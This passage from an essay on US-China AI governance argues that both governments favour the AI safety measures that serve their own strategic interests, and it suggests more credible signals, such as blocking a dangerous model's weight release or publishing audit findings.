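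Xiao writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese and American experts share similar concerns. Her institute at Tsinghua has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings. She has an interest in saying the two sides agree, but she also has years of experience in these talks. The experts' sincerity doesn't tell us what their governments will do with their arguments.

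Sebastian Mallaby argues in *The AI Trilemma*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the American government has to keep its lead over China, prevent a catastrophe and reassure a worried public at the same time. An official under those pressures will prefer safety measures that also preserve the lead, and can sincerely believe in them. The same is probably true of Chinese officials, who prefer safety measures that leave open models alone.

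Safety talk does not seem to be merely a tactic for either country, but each does seem to choose the safety measures that suit it. Adopting measures that do not suit it would send a more credible signal. China has not blocked a leading company from publishing a model's weights on the grounds that the model was too dangerous, though GLM-5.3's score on the vulnerability test would have been an occasion to consider doing so. The United States could publish what the new auditors find at its own companies, including embarrassing findings that Chinese newspapers would want to print.
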